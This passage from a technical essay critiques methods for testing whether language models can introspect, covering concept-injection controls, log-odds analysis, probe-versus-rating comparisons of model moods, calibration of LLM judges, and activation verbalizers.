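A "yes" about the wrong model may reflect more than response bias. A model that detects a real disturbance but can't tell where it came from might attribute it to whichever model it is asked about. The third-person control therefore tests whether the report is about the model's own state, and a model could fail it while still detecting something.

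### Logits instead of answer rates

Equal shifts in log-odds can look very different in answer rates. The log-odds of "yes" are its logit minus the logit of "no". If an injection raises them from −10 to −6, the probability of "yes" goes from 0.005% to 0.25%, and the model still almost always says "no". If it raises them from −2 to 2, the probability goes from 12% to 88%. The log-odds rise by 4 in both cases, but only the second rise would show up in a count of answers.

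The forum post on 14 open models mentioned earlier therefore takes the shift in log-odds that each injection causes on the detection question and subtracts the shift it causes on a factual question such as "Is the Earth flat?" If a model notices injections, the difference should be clearly positive. The average difference was +0.013, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.138 to 0.163, so the shift on the detection question was not measurably larger overall.

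Individual models differed widely, from +4.14 for a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters to −2.83 for one with 32 billion, and two others scored +3.27 and −2.79. With differences that large, the interval is too narrow to apply to open models in general. Even if the remaining ten had all scored the same, an interval that treated the 14 as a sample of open models would extend about 1.1 on either side of the average.

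The post attributes the shifts to the effect described earlier, in which injection pulls the log-odds of confident answers toward zero, whether they are positive or negative. It tests this by reversing the questions to ask "Was this a control trial?" and "Is the Earth round?" The results for individual models were again mixed, but across all the questions, strongly negative log-odds tended to rise and strongly positive ones tended to fall.

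If this is right, subtracting the shift on a factual question can overcorrect. Suppose an injection shrinks all log-odds by 30%. A detection question that starts at −5 rises by 1.5, while "Is the Earth flat?", starting at −12, rises by 3.6. Subtracting the second shift from the first gives −2.1, which would cancel out a real detection effect of that size. The control question should therefore start from about the same log-odds as the detection question.

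A correlation between the two shifts is even harder to interpret. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) compares the detection question with "Do you believe that 1+1=3?" in Llama 3.1 8B, across three layers and four strengths. The log-odds of the two questions correlated at .999, and those of the control question averaged −0.006. The study concludes that the model's "yes" reflects genuine sensitivity and not a bias. But a correlation that high means that the two answers moved almost in step, as they would if a bias were moving both. Log-odds near zero also mean that "yes" and "no" were about equally likely, when the model should clearly answer "no" to the control question. The detection question may still have shifted further than the control, but a correlation can't show that.

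On the forum, Pearson-Vogel's team objected that the experiments with 14 models, unlike their own, left the vector active while the models answered, so it could distort the answer directly. The objection is fair, and their design rules out that distortion, but not a lasting disturbance that affects other answers too. On the detection question, the rise from 0.8% to 39.9% is a shift of about 4.4 in log-odds. On a question with a clear "no", a rise from 0.001% to 0.19% would be a larger shift, 5.2, and still count as "under 0.2 percentage points". Reporting the team's factual controls as log-odds would show whether those answers moved as far.

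Lederman and Mahowald's log-odds are better evidence against a general pull toward zero. They used the logit lens to compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no" at each layer on trials where Qwen and Llama denied detecting anything. In the middle layers, the ratio of "yes" to "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection, but it fell again in the late layers. On factual questions that the models normally answered with "no", injection mostly left the ratio unchanged or lowered it. In the forum post, Qwen3-235B was also one of four models whose shifts on the two kinds of question were only weakly correlated. The pull toward zero may therefore vary in strength between models.

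### Matching and mismatching concepts

Even a shift that is specific to the detection question may not depend on which concept the researcher injected. In the forum post's test of this, the question named a concept, and the researcher injected either that concept or one of the five least similar to it. A model that can identify the concept in its activations should say "yes" more readily when the named and injected concepts match. Across 50 concepts, none of the 14 models showed a significant difference.

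This is strong evidence against a content-specific "yes" in those models. It doesn't show that they fail to detect injections, because a model that detects a disturbance but not its content would also respond equally to both. The result fits Lederman and Mahowald's view that detection is content-agnostic.

Hahami, Jain and Sinha (2025), in *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source*, found a similar weakness in Llama 3.1 8B. With Lindsey's prompt, the model detected and named the concept on 20% of trials at the best setting, the same rate as Claude Opus 4.1. When the prompt instead named the concept and asked whether it had been injected, the model answered correctly 60% of the time at the best setting, compared with 50% for guessing. Across all of the many settings tested, the success rate with Lindsey's prompt was only 3.3%.

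They report that the model did much better at judging whether an injection was weak, moderate, strong or very strong, with up to 70% accuracy compared with 25% for guessing. But the 70% comes from trials with a strength of 9, where the correct answer is always "moderate". A model that said "moderate" 70% of the time by default would score the same. Across all settings, accuracy was 18.3%, which is below chance, though incoherent replies count as failures. A better test would inject the same concept at two strengths, in random order, and ask which was stronger.

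### Concepts that come from the prompt

The controls so far change the question. Singh and colleagues kept the question and changed the source of the disturbance. In the prompt-only trials described earlier, they told the model that it was obsessed with a concept and had to bring it up in every reply. They first let the model choose only between an injection and no injection. The table gives the share of replies that claimed an injection:

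| Model | Nothing done | Concept injected | Concept in prompt only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.0% | 10.9% | 48.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.6% | 35.8% | 32.9% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.8% |

Gemma reported an injection more than four times as often when the concept was only in the prompt as when it was injected. The usual standard compares injection trials with untouched trials, and by that standard Gemma appears to detect injections, with some hits and no false positives. For Llama, d′ is 0.49 when injection trials are compared with untouched trials and 0.08 when they are compared with prompt-only trials.

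One could object that the two options forced the models into this mistake. A model that notices something odd about the prompt has no way to say so except by reporting an injection. Singh and colleagues therefore added a third option, prompt manipulation, and the models still did badly. With one version of the prompt, Llama 3.1 70B gave these answers:

| What the researchers did | "Nothing" | "Injection" | "Prompt manipulation" |
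|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injected a concept | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Put the concept in the prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

Singh and colleagues count this as a failure because the model attributed injections to the prompt almost as often as it identified them correctly. But in the table, when the model claimed that the researchers had done something, it chose "injection" more often after a real injection (52%) than after a manipulated prompt (38%). These rates give a d′ of about 0.3, which may not hold for other concepts because detection rates varied so much between concepts.

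The choice of layer may also have made the test harder. Singh and colleagues used the layer and strength that gave the most correct answers, and for most models the layer was between 2 and 8. A vector added that early passes through nearly all of the model's processing, much as a change to the text would. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found the highest detection rates in Gemma for injections in the middle layers, which might be easier for models to distinguish from a manipulated prompt.

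### A default "no" inside the model

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* addresses possible response bias by looking for the parts of Gemma 3 27B that produce the report. It describes a two-stage circuit. In the layers just after the injection, a very large number of features, called evidence carriers, each respond to disturbances in a particular direction. They suppress a smaller set of features in later layers, called gates, which promote the answer "no". The gates are active when there is no injection, so the model outputs "no". If an injection is strong enough, the carriers suppress the gates and the model can output "yes".

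Resetting the gates to their normal values greatly reduced detection, as an earlier section described. When the researchers instead copied the gates' values from injection trials into trials without an injection, the model reported one up to 25.1% of the time. Removing the 200 features that most directly promoted "yes" made no meaningful difference. The injection therefore seems to work by suppressing the model's default "no" rather than by promoting "yes".

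The researchers also tested whether concepts are detectable only because their vectors point in a direction that favors "yes". If so, reversing a vector should stop it from causing a report. For pairs of easily detected concepts, they injected the difference between the two vectors in both directions. In 23.3% of pairs, both directions caused a report, which a single direction that favors "yes" can't explain.

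But the circuit doesn't rule out a disturbance that also affects answers to other questions. Many of the gates are also active in ordinary text just before or during a negative answer. If they support "no" in general, suppressing them should weaken other confident "no" answers too, as the forum post found in some models. Measuring the gates while Gemma answers "Is the Earth flat?" under injection would help settle this.

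The circuit seems to come from the training that turns a base model into an assistant. In the open model OLMo 3.1 32B, the hit rate first exceeded the false positive rate after direct preference optimization, which trains a model to prefer one of two answers. The hit rate was 11.5 percentage points below the false positive rate before that stage and 9.8 points above it afterward. When the researchers repeated this training with shuffled preferences, the difference nearly vanished.

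This looks like a gain in sensitivity, since a change of criterion alone can't turn a d′ of zero into a positive one, but a pull of the log-odds toward zero would produce much the same pattern. Gemma's base version says "yes" 42.3% of the time without an injection, so its log-odds are already near zero and a pull would barely change them. The trained version almost always says "no", so a pull could make "yes" much more common. Comparing the two versions can't separate these explanations without a control question that has similar starting log-odds.

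### What happens when refusal is removed

Assistants also learn to refuse some requests, and this may teach them to deny having internal states. The researchers removed a direction in Gemma's activations that causes refusals. At an injection strength of 2, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false positives rose from 0% to 7.3%. They conclude the model can detect far more than it normally reports.

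The estimated improvement in Gemma's detection after removing refusal depends on the correction. Under the content-or-default model, with F as the chance rate, the share of injections that Gemma read rose from 11% to 61%. In signal detection theory, d′ was 1.81 after refusal was removed. It would also have been 1.81 before if the true false positive rate was then about 0.12%, in which case removing refusal lowered the criterion without improving sensitivity. Ruling out a rate of 0.12% would take about 2,500 control trials without a false positive.

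The two corrections also make different predictions about a model that simply becomes more willing to say "yes". If Gemma started with r at 10.8% and extra guessing raised its false positives to 7.3%, its hit rate would rise to 17.3%. At the same false-positive rate, a model with graded evidence and a d′ of 1.81 would have a hit rate of 63.8%. A researcher can test which prediction is closer to the truth by changing the model's willingness in small steps, for instance by removing only part of the refusal direction, and plotting hits against false positives. The content-or-default model predicts a straight line, while signal detection theory predicts a curve that rises steeply at first.

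Either way, the result supports the claim that Gemma's "no" answers conceal some evidence of the injection, but it doesn't show that this evidence is specific to injections.

The researchers also trained a single vector that improves the model's reports when added to the model at all times. On 100 concepts left out of the training, it raised detection by 75 percentage points at the best layer, with no false positives. If the true false positive rate was below 1%, d′ must have been at least 3. That is more impressive than removing refusal, but the training taught the model to say "yes" after an injection and "no" otherwise. The result shows what a model can learn to report, so it can't be used to correct an untrained model's reports.

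### Choosing a control

A control should match the injection trial in everything except what the report is supposed to be about. The stronger the claim, the more the two have to share:

| Claim | Compare with |
|---|---|
| Injection makes this model say "yes" to this question | The same prompt with nothing injected |
| The effect isn't a general change in its answers | The same injection with a false or absurd question that starts from similar log-odds |
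| The report is about the model's own state | The same injection with an equally long question about another model |
| The "yes" depends on which concept is present | A different concept from the one named in the question |
| The model can tell an injection from an unusual prompt | The same concept in the prompt, with nothing injected |

The researcher then calculates d′ using the "yes" rate from the relevant control in place of F. Any control that includes an injection uses the same layers, strengths and concepts. If a model passes the first two comparisons but fails the last, its "yes" is evidence that something unusual has happened, but not that anyone has altered its activations.

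## Correcting ratings when the true state is unknown

Most self-reports are about states that researchers did not inject, such as a model's mood during a conversation or its confidence in an answer. Without a known target, a researcher can't count correct reports, but can still use a probe to check whether the model's ratings change with its state, which they would not do if the model were giving a fixed default answer.

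### The typical profile

Suppose a researcher uses probes to read four states from a model's activations, converts the readings to a scale from 0 to 9, and asks the model to rate the same states:

| | Happiness | Interest | Focus | Impulsivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe readings in this session | 6 | 8 | 7 | 3 |
| Average readings over many sessions | 7 | 7 | 8 | 2 |
| The model's ratings in this session | 7 | 7 | 8 | 2 |

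The ratings correlate with this session's readings at .91, but they only repeat the typical profile, so they contain no information about this session. The correlation is high because impulsivity is usually far below the other three states, and any ratings that put it there will correlate highly. Even ratings of 8, 6, 9 and 1 correlate at .78, although every one of them departs from the average in the wrong direction.

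Psychologists have the same problem when they study how well people judge personality. Most people are more friendly than cruel, so a judge who describes everyone that way will seem perceptive. *A More Complete Picture of Personality* therefore distinguishes a normative component, the average profile, from a distinctive component, how an individual differs from that average. Furr (2008), in *A Framework for Profile Similarity*, combines both components and overall similarity in one framework. A judge has normative accuracy if their judgements match the average profile, and distinctive accuracy if they match the individual's differences from it.

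To measure distinctive accuracy in the example, the researcher subtracts the averages from the readings and the ratings. The readings differ from their averages by −1, +1, −1 and +1. The ratings exactly match their averages, so the model shows no distinctive accuracy. If the model had given ratings of 6, 7, 7 and 3, the raw correlation would have risen only from .91 to .98, but the differences from the averages would have correlated at .90.

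The researcher should subtract the model's average ratings, not the average readings, from its ratings. A model that always reports 8, 5, 8 and 2 has no distinctive accuracy. Subtracting the average readings would leave departures of +1, −2, 0 and 0, which happen to correlate with this session's departures at −.69.

With many sessions, the researcher can estimate both kinds of accuracy at once. The psychologist Jeremy Biesanz introduced a model for this in 2010. In a simplified form, it is

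rating = b₀ + b₁ · (average reading) + b₂ · (reading − average reading) + error

where b₁ measures normative accuracy and b₂ distinctive accuracy. A model that always repeats the average profile has a b₁ of 1 and a b₂ of 0. The ratings of 8, 6, 9 and 1 also fit a b₁ of 1, but their b₂ is −1.

The same distinction applies to confidence. If a model answers 90% of questions correctly and always reports 90% confidence, its average confidence matches its accuracy, but its reports don't show which answers are wrong.

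### Cronbach's four components

This way of separating kinds of accuracy goes back to the psychologist Lee Cronbach, who showed in 1955 that a single accuracy score mixes several different things. Applied to a model's ratings, his method writes the rating of state k in session s as

x(s, k) = m + a(s) + b(k) + d(s, k)

Here m is the average of all the ratings, a(s) is how far session s is above or below it, b(k) is how far state k is above or below it, and d(s, k) is whatever remains. The researcher divides up the readings in the same way. The mean squared difference between ratings and readings is then the sum of four parts, one for each term:

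| Component | What the model has to get right | Could a fixed default get it right? |
|---|---|---|
| Elevation | The overall level | Yes |
| Differential elevation | Which sessions are high on all states | No |
| Stereotype accuracy | Which states are usually high | Yes |
| Differential accuracy | Which states are unusually high or low in this session | No |

A researcher can rarely check elevation for a model's moods, because probe scores have no natural units and nobody knows which score should count as a 7. The choice of similarity measure therefore matters, since elevation affects a squared difference but not a correlation. Carlier, Karch and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Comparison of Measures for Assessing Profile Similarity in Dyads* that it is still unclear what information each of the many available measures conveys.

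Removing the typical profile also removes any credit for correctly reporting a constant state. If a model really were equally focused in every session, its accurate ratings would look just like a constant default. The researcher can reduce this problem by choosing conversations likely to produce different states.

### Ratings and probes in 800 conversations

In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi did this with eight open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each model had 100 ten-turn conversations, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash playing the user. Sixty of the topics were everyday, and the other 40 were meant to bring out a particular state, such as boredom or distraction.

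They built probes for happiness, interest, focus and impulsivity. For happiness, they had each model answer neutral questions twice, once instructed to be happy and once instructed to be sad. The probe's direction was the difference between the average activations in the two conditions, adjusted for how much each coordinate varied.

After every turn, they asked the model to rate each state from 0 to 9 in a separate copy of the conversation, so the questions and ratings couldn't influence later turns.

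Over ten turns, the average ratings of happiness, interest, focus and impulsivity all rose, by 0.30 to 0.86 points. The probe scores rose only for impulsivity and fell for the other three states, by 0.33 to 0.63 standard deviations. A default that rises as a conversation gets longer would produce rising ratings like these, so subtracting one fixed average is not enough to correct them. Martorell and Bianchi removed the gradual change over turns before measuring how the ratings and probes were related.

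They analysed each state separately, so a model couldn't score well by knowing that it is usually more focused than impulsive. The table gives the average association across models, in standard deviations of rating per standard deviation of probe score:

| State | Probe over the reply before the question | Probe at the start of the answer | Probe after the user's real next message |
|---|---|---|---|
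| Happiness | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.04 |
| Interest | 0.02 | 0.27 | −0.02 |
| Focus | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Impulsivity | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

The eight models and four states make 32 combinations. Before the question, 13 of them had a positive and statistically significant association, and in these the probe explained 2.0% of the variance in the ratings. After the question, 19 did, and the probe explained 13.6%. Selecting only the significant results inflates both figures. Across all 32 combinations, the probe explained 1.0% of the variance before the question and 8.4% after it.

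### What the question does to the reading

Asking for a rating changed the probe scores. Martorell and Bianchi compared scores at the start of the model's answer to the rating question with scores at the start of its reply to the user's real next message, and found a median difference of 3.1 standard deviations. Scores at the start of consecutive ordinary replies had a median correlation of .50, but after a rating question the correlation with the next ordinary reply fell to .12. They conclude that asking about a state disturbs it, so the rating describes the disturbed state.

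However, questions unrelated to feelings moved the scores just as far. Asking the model to rate the length of its last response also produced a median difference of 3.1 standard deviations, mostly in the same directions. Happiness and interest fell, and impulsivity rose.

The format of the questions may explain part of this. Every question told the model to reply with only a number, and the instructions used for the "bored" end of the interest probe told it to keep its responses minimal. The interest score, which fell the furthest, may therefore have dropped because the model was about to give a very short answer. Asking about mood in a way that invites a long answer would help separate the two explanations.

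The closer match after the question is also ambiguous, because Martorell and Bianchi took that reading from the same activations that produce the rating. They acknowledge that the probe may partly be detecting the rating itself. After the question about length, the happiness probe's association with the happiness rating was only 0.07 instead of 0.33, which is consistent with the probe detecting the number the model is about to give.

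The question asks how the model feels "right now", while the earlier reading covers its previous reply. Asking instead how it had felt while writing that reply raised the associations with the earlier reading by at most 0.05.

Confidence may behave differently from mood. *Don't Ask* cites a finding by Kumaran and colleagues that models form their confidence while writing an answer and hold it until someone asks. If so, asking a model about its confidence could retrieve a state that existed before the question.

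### One rating for several states

If a happiness rating reflects happiness, it should follow the happiness probe more closely than the other three probes. After the question, the rating was most strongly associated with the probe for the same state in 9 of the 32 combinations, while assigning the probes to states at random would give 8 on average. In Llama 3.1 8B, the happiness rating had an association of 0.10 with the happiness probe and 0.77 with the interest probe.

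A second comparison is slightly more favourable to the ratings. On average, a rating's association with its own probe was 0.08 below its association with the strongest of the other three. Some gap is expected by chance, because the strongest of three probes will often beat a single probe. With randomly assigned probes the gap was 0.15, so the ratings were associated with their own probes slightly more strongly than chance would predict.

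Happiness and focus ratings also correlated at .42, while the probe scores for the same two states correlated at −.05 before the question. In Cronbach's terms, the models seem to rate some conversations higher on several states at once, without a matching rise in the probes. A researcher can remove this tendency by subtracting each conversation's average rating from its individual ratings. But the remainders must then sum to zero, so with only four states, a fall in one rating will look like a rise in the others.

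Martorell and Bianchi also asked the models to rate how happy, interested, focused or impulsive the *user* seemed. The models' self-ratings had associations of 0.27 to 0.38 with these ratings of the user, and not much stronger ones, 0.31 to 0.44, with ratings of "the assistant" in the third person. For focus, the self-ratings were closer to those of the user than to those of the assistant. The ratings may largely reflect the mood of the conversation, whoever the question is about.

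Larger models were better at distinguishing themselves from the user, but their ratings didn't follow the earlier probe reading any more closely. The largest had 27 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the much larger models released by 2026.

### Are the probes a fair standard?

A weak association could also mean that the probes are poor. Martorell and Bianchi tested them in two ways that don't involve ratings. They steered replies up or down along each probe's direction and had another model judge which reply sounded happier, more interested and so on. The judge was right in 63% to 97% of cases, depending on the model and state. They also told the models to reply in the happiest or saddest way possible, then removed the instruction before scoring the replies with the probes. The scores differed in the expected direction in all 32 combinations, and significantly in 31.

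Random error in the probes is unlikely to account for the weak results. Measurement error reduces the variance that two measures share:

observed share = true share × reliability of the probe × reliability of the rating

Reliability is the fraction of a measure's variance that isn't random error. The correlation of .50 between consecutive replies suggests that a single reading has a reliability of at least about .50. With a reliability of .50, correcting for error in the probe would double the share from 1% to 2%. Readings may be less reliable within a conversation, since part of the .50 correlation comes from lasting differences between conversations. But reliability would have to be extremely low to hide a strong relationship.

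A more serious worry is that the probes measure the wrong thing. The researchers built and tested them on how replies *sound*, so the probes may detect the tone of the text rather than a state behind it. Martorell and Bianchi accept this, but argue that a rating that doesn't even match the tone of the model's last reply is a poor measure. That criticism is fair if the rating is meant to describe tone, but it doesn't show that the rating is wrong about another internal state that the probe misses.

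### Correcting scores with random numbers

Without a probe, a researcher can still try to remove a model's preference for certain numbers. Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026), in *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, did this for models that grade text. They asked the model for a random number on the grading scale, using ten differently worded requests, and averaged the probabilities it gave each number. They then adjusted the logit of each possible score y:

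corrected logit(y) = logit(y) + λ · [log U(y) − log P(y when picking at random)]

U(y) is the probability of each number if all were equally likely, and λ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose a model picks 7 40% of the time when asked for a random number from 0 to 9, where an even spread would give 10%. The correction divides the weight of 7 by four when λ = 1, or by two when λ = 0.5, and then rescales the probabilities. With λ = 1, this is contextual calibration with a request for a random number in place of "N/A".

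In a second version, they put the grading instructions before the request for a random number, in case the model's preferences depend on the task. The table shows how well the scores from five open models matched human scores, as average rank correlations:

| What the model graded | No correction | Random numbers | Random numbers with instructions | Contextual calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence of a summary | .344 | .350 | .380 | .368 |
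| Similarity of two sentences | .619 | .650 | .715 | .681 |
| Relatedness of two sentences | .563 | .581 | .617 | .628 |
| Helpfulness of a reply | .130 | .144 | .138 | .156 |

The version with instructions did best on two of the four tasks, and contextual calibration did best on the other two. Much of the largest gain, on sentence similarity, came from Llama 3.1 8B, which improved from .075 to .470 while the other four models gained an average of .02.

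The correction can improve the level of the scores much more than their order. On summaries, the version with instructions cut the average squared error by more than half, from 2.15 to 1.02, but raised the rank correlation only from .344 to .380. One reason is that the order can change only when the model gives probability to three or more scores. If it puts all its probability on two scores, say 7 and 8, the correction shifts the log-odds between them by the same amount for every item, so the average score changes but the items stay in the same order.

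This limits the method's use for self-reports. It mainly corrects what Cronbach calls elevation, which researchers usually can't check for moods. To find out whether a rating follows changes in a state, they need the ratings to rank the sessions correctly. They can remove a constant preference more simply by subtracting each state's average rating.

The helpfulness task shows another weakness of the correction. Human graders gave the top score of 4 most often, but most of the models usually gave 3. The models had little preference for 3 when picking random numbers, so the correction made 3 even more likely. Similarly, a model may rate its happiness at 7 because it learned to sound content, not because it favors the number 7, and random draws would not reveal that habit.

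Like several calibration methods described earlier, this one assumes that an unbiased model would give every answer equally often. That assumption is wrong for a grader if most replies deserve a 4, and for a model rating a state that is usually the same. Adding the task's instructions may make this worse, because the model could then pick numbers that seem plausible for the task. The correction would then remove that knowledge along with the bias.

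Asato and colleagues chose λ by trying values from 0.1 to 1 on texts that people had already scored. When they extended the range to 10, the average rank correlation on summaries fell from .380 to .314 for the version with instructions, because the value that worked best on the first set of texts often did worse on new ones. Self-reports of mood have no human scores to tune on, so a researcher using the method would have to fix λ in advance and report how the results change with other values.

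### What an observer could predict from the conversation

Even a rating that changes correctly from session to session may be inferred from the text of the conversation, so it also needs to pass an observer test like Nisbett and Wilson's. If a user shares good news and the model rates its happiness at 9, the model may have worked out how an assistant would feel in such a conversation.

Singh and colleagues applied the input-only classifiers mentioned earlier to an experiment by Ji-An and colleagues. In that experiment, models read short descriptions of actions, such as telling a baby "I loved her", each with a label based on the model's own activations while reading it. After enough examples, the models could predict the labels of new descriptions, which seemed to show that they had access to their own activations.

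Ji-An and colleagues based some of the labels on the directions along which the activations varied most. The classifiers predicted these labels at least as well as the models did, using only the input embeddings, which are the fixed lists of numbers that represent tokens before the first layer processes them.

The other labels came from a probe trained to detect immoral actions. The models could have predicted those labels by judging the actions, without access to their own activations. Singh and colleagues therefore shuffled the moral labels before training the probe, which produced a direction with no obvious meaning. A model with access to its activations could in principle still learn to report where each description fell along that direction, but the models' accuracy dropped almost to the level of always guessing the more common label.

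They found the same weakness in an experiment by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, in which models predicted how strongly they held two conflicting beliefs, for instance that the capital of France is Paris or Rome. The researchers sorted the strength of each belief into three levels. Gemma 3 27B predicted the level correctly 48% of the time for the true belief and 42% for the false one. A classifier given only the embeddings of "France" and "Rome" scored 57% and 50%. The classifiers learned from about 450 examples and the models from only 30, so the comparison doesn't fairly measure skill, but it does show that the names alone contained enough information to match the models' accuracy.

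A researcher can apply the same test to ratings. One way is to have a different model read the transcript and estimate the state, then calculate how closely the ratings follow the probe once the observer's estimate is taken into account:

partial correlation = (r₁ − r₂ · r₃) / √[(1 − r₂²) · (1 − r₃²)]

Here r₁ is the correlation between rating and probe, r₂ between observer and probe, and r₃ between observer and rating. If r₁ is .40 and the other two are .60, the partial correlation is only .06, so almost all the information in the rating about the probe reading could have come from the transcript.

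A low partial correlation doesn't prove that the model ignored its internal state. A conversation can cause a state that the model may then report correctly, even though an observer could have predicted it. The observer also has to be limited in some way, because the activations are calculated from the text and an exact copy of the model could reproduce them all. Singh and colleagues similarly claim only that the original results didn't require access to internal states, and that a better version of the experiment might.

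### When another model reads the activations

Replacing the self-report with a direct description of the model's activations doesn't remove the problem. In activation verbalization, researchers feed one model's activations into a second model and ask it questions about them. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, compared two such methods with a model that saw only the original text.

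The questions were about facts related to the text, such as the currency of a country it mentioned. With Llama 3.1 8B, the better verbalizer, LIT, answered 64% correctly on average, the same as the model that saw only the text. The other method, Patchscopes, reached 38%. With Ministral 8B, the text-only model answered 68% correctly, compared with 61% for LIT and 27% for Patchscopes.

Li and colleagues then trained a model to reconstruct the original text from the activations. When an ordinary Llama model answered the questions from these imperfect reconstructions, it again got 64% right. LIT could therefore have been recovering the text and answering from general knowledge.

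To separate the two sources of knowledge, the researchers invented people and trained the target model on their biographies. In one version, details such as nationality and favourite food fitted the stereotypes associated with each person's name. LIT named the right country 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the details among the people, it was right only 3% of the time, and the verbalizers' answers matched the original stereotypes better than the shuffled facts. When they made up the details as well, both methods scored zero on every question. The verbalizers had been giving the answers the names suggested, much as a model asked about an injected thought may answer "apple".

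In another test, the verbalizer had learned the made-up facts but the target model had not. LIT still gave answers matching those facts 12% to 45% of the time, although the target model's activations couldn't have contained them. Each question had no more than ten possible answers, so some of the matches would have been lucky guesses, but a rate of 45% is hard to explain by guessing.

### Changing the state but not the text

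The most direct way to rule out the text as the source of a self-report is to change the model's state without changing what an observer can read, which training can do. Singh and colleagues describe a study in which Plunkett and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to make choices for 100 imaginary people, such as which apartment to buy. They gave each person random preferences but showed the model only examples of the resulting choices. When they later asked the model how much weight it gave to each feature, its answers correlated at .54 with the weights behind its choices. The answers of a model without this training correlated with those weights at only .10.

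Neither common sense about what people want nor a fixed default can explain that difference. The model also couldn't have worked out the weights by rereading its choices, because those were in separate conversations. But it may have learned facts about its preferences during training and recalled them when asked. In that case, its reports would be good evidence of its lasting preferences but wouldn't show that it can observe a passing mood.

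For moods, researchers can use steering. When Martorell and Bianchi steered models along the probe for the state being rated, the rating moved in the expected direction in 25 of the 32 combinations. But they steered during the conversation, the question and the answer, so the vector could have pushed the model directly towards a higher or lower digit. In Llama 3.2 1B, some random directions of the same length moved the rating by almost four points.

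With Llama 3.2 3B, they also steered different parts of the text separately. The table gives the change in the rating, in points, when they reversed the steering from the low end of the state to the high end:

| State | Steering before the question only | Steering from the question onwards | Steering throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | −0.01 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Interest | 0.02 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
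| Focus | 0.81 | 1.86 | 2.75 |
| Impulsivity | 0.04 | 1.36 | 1.54 |

Steering before the question moved the probe score by 9 to 16 standard deviations but hardly changed the ratings of happiness, interest and impulsivity. Only the focus rating changed much, and steering only the model's last reply moved even that by just 0.05 points. The model could have used the altered state when it answered, because it keeps its computations for earlier tokens, as in Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' experiment. The small changes are therefore stronger evidence than the weak correlations that the first three ratings didn't depend on the earlier state, at least along the directions the probes measure. This evidence comes from one small model, and nobody has shown that larger ones would behave the same way.
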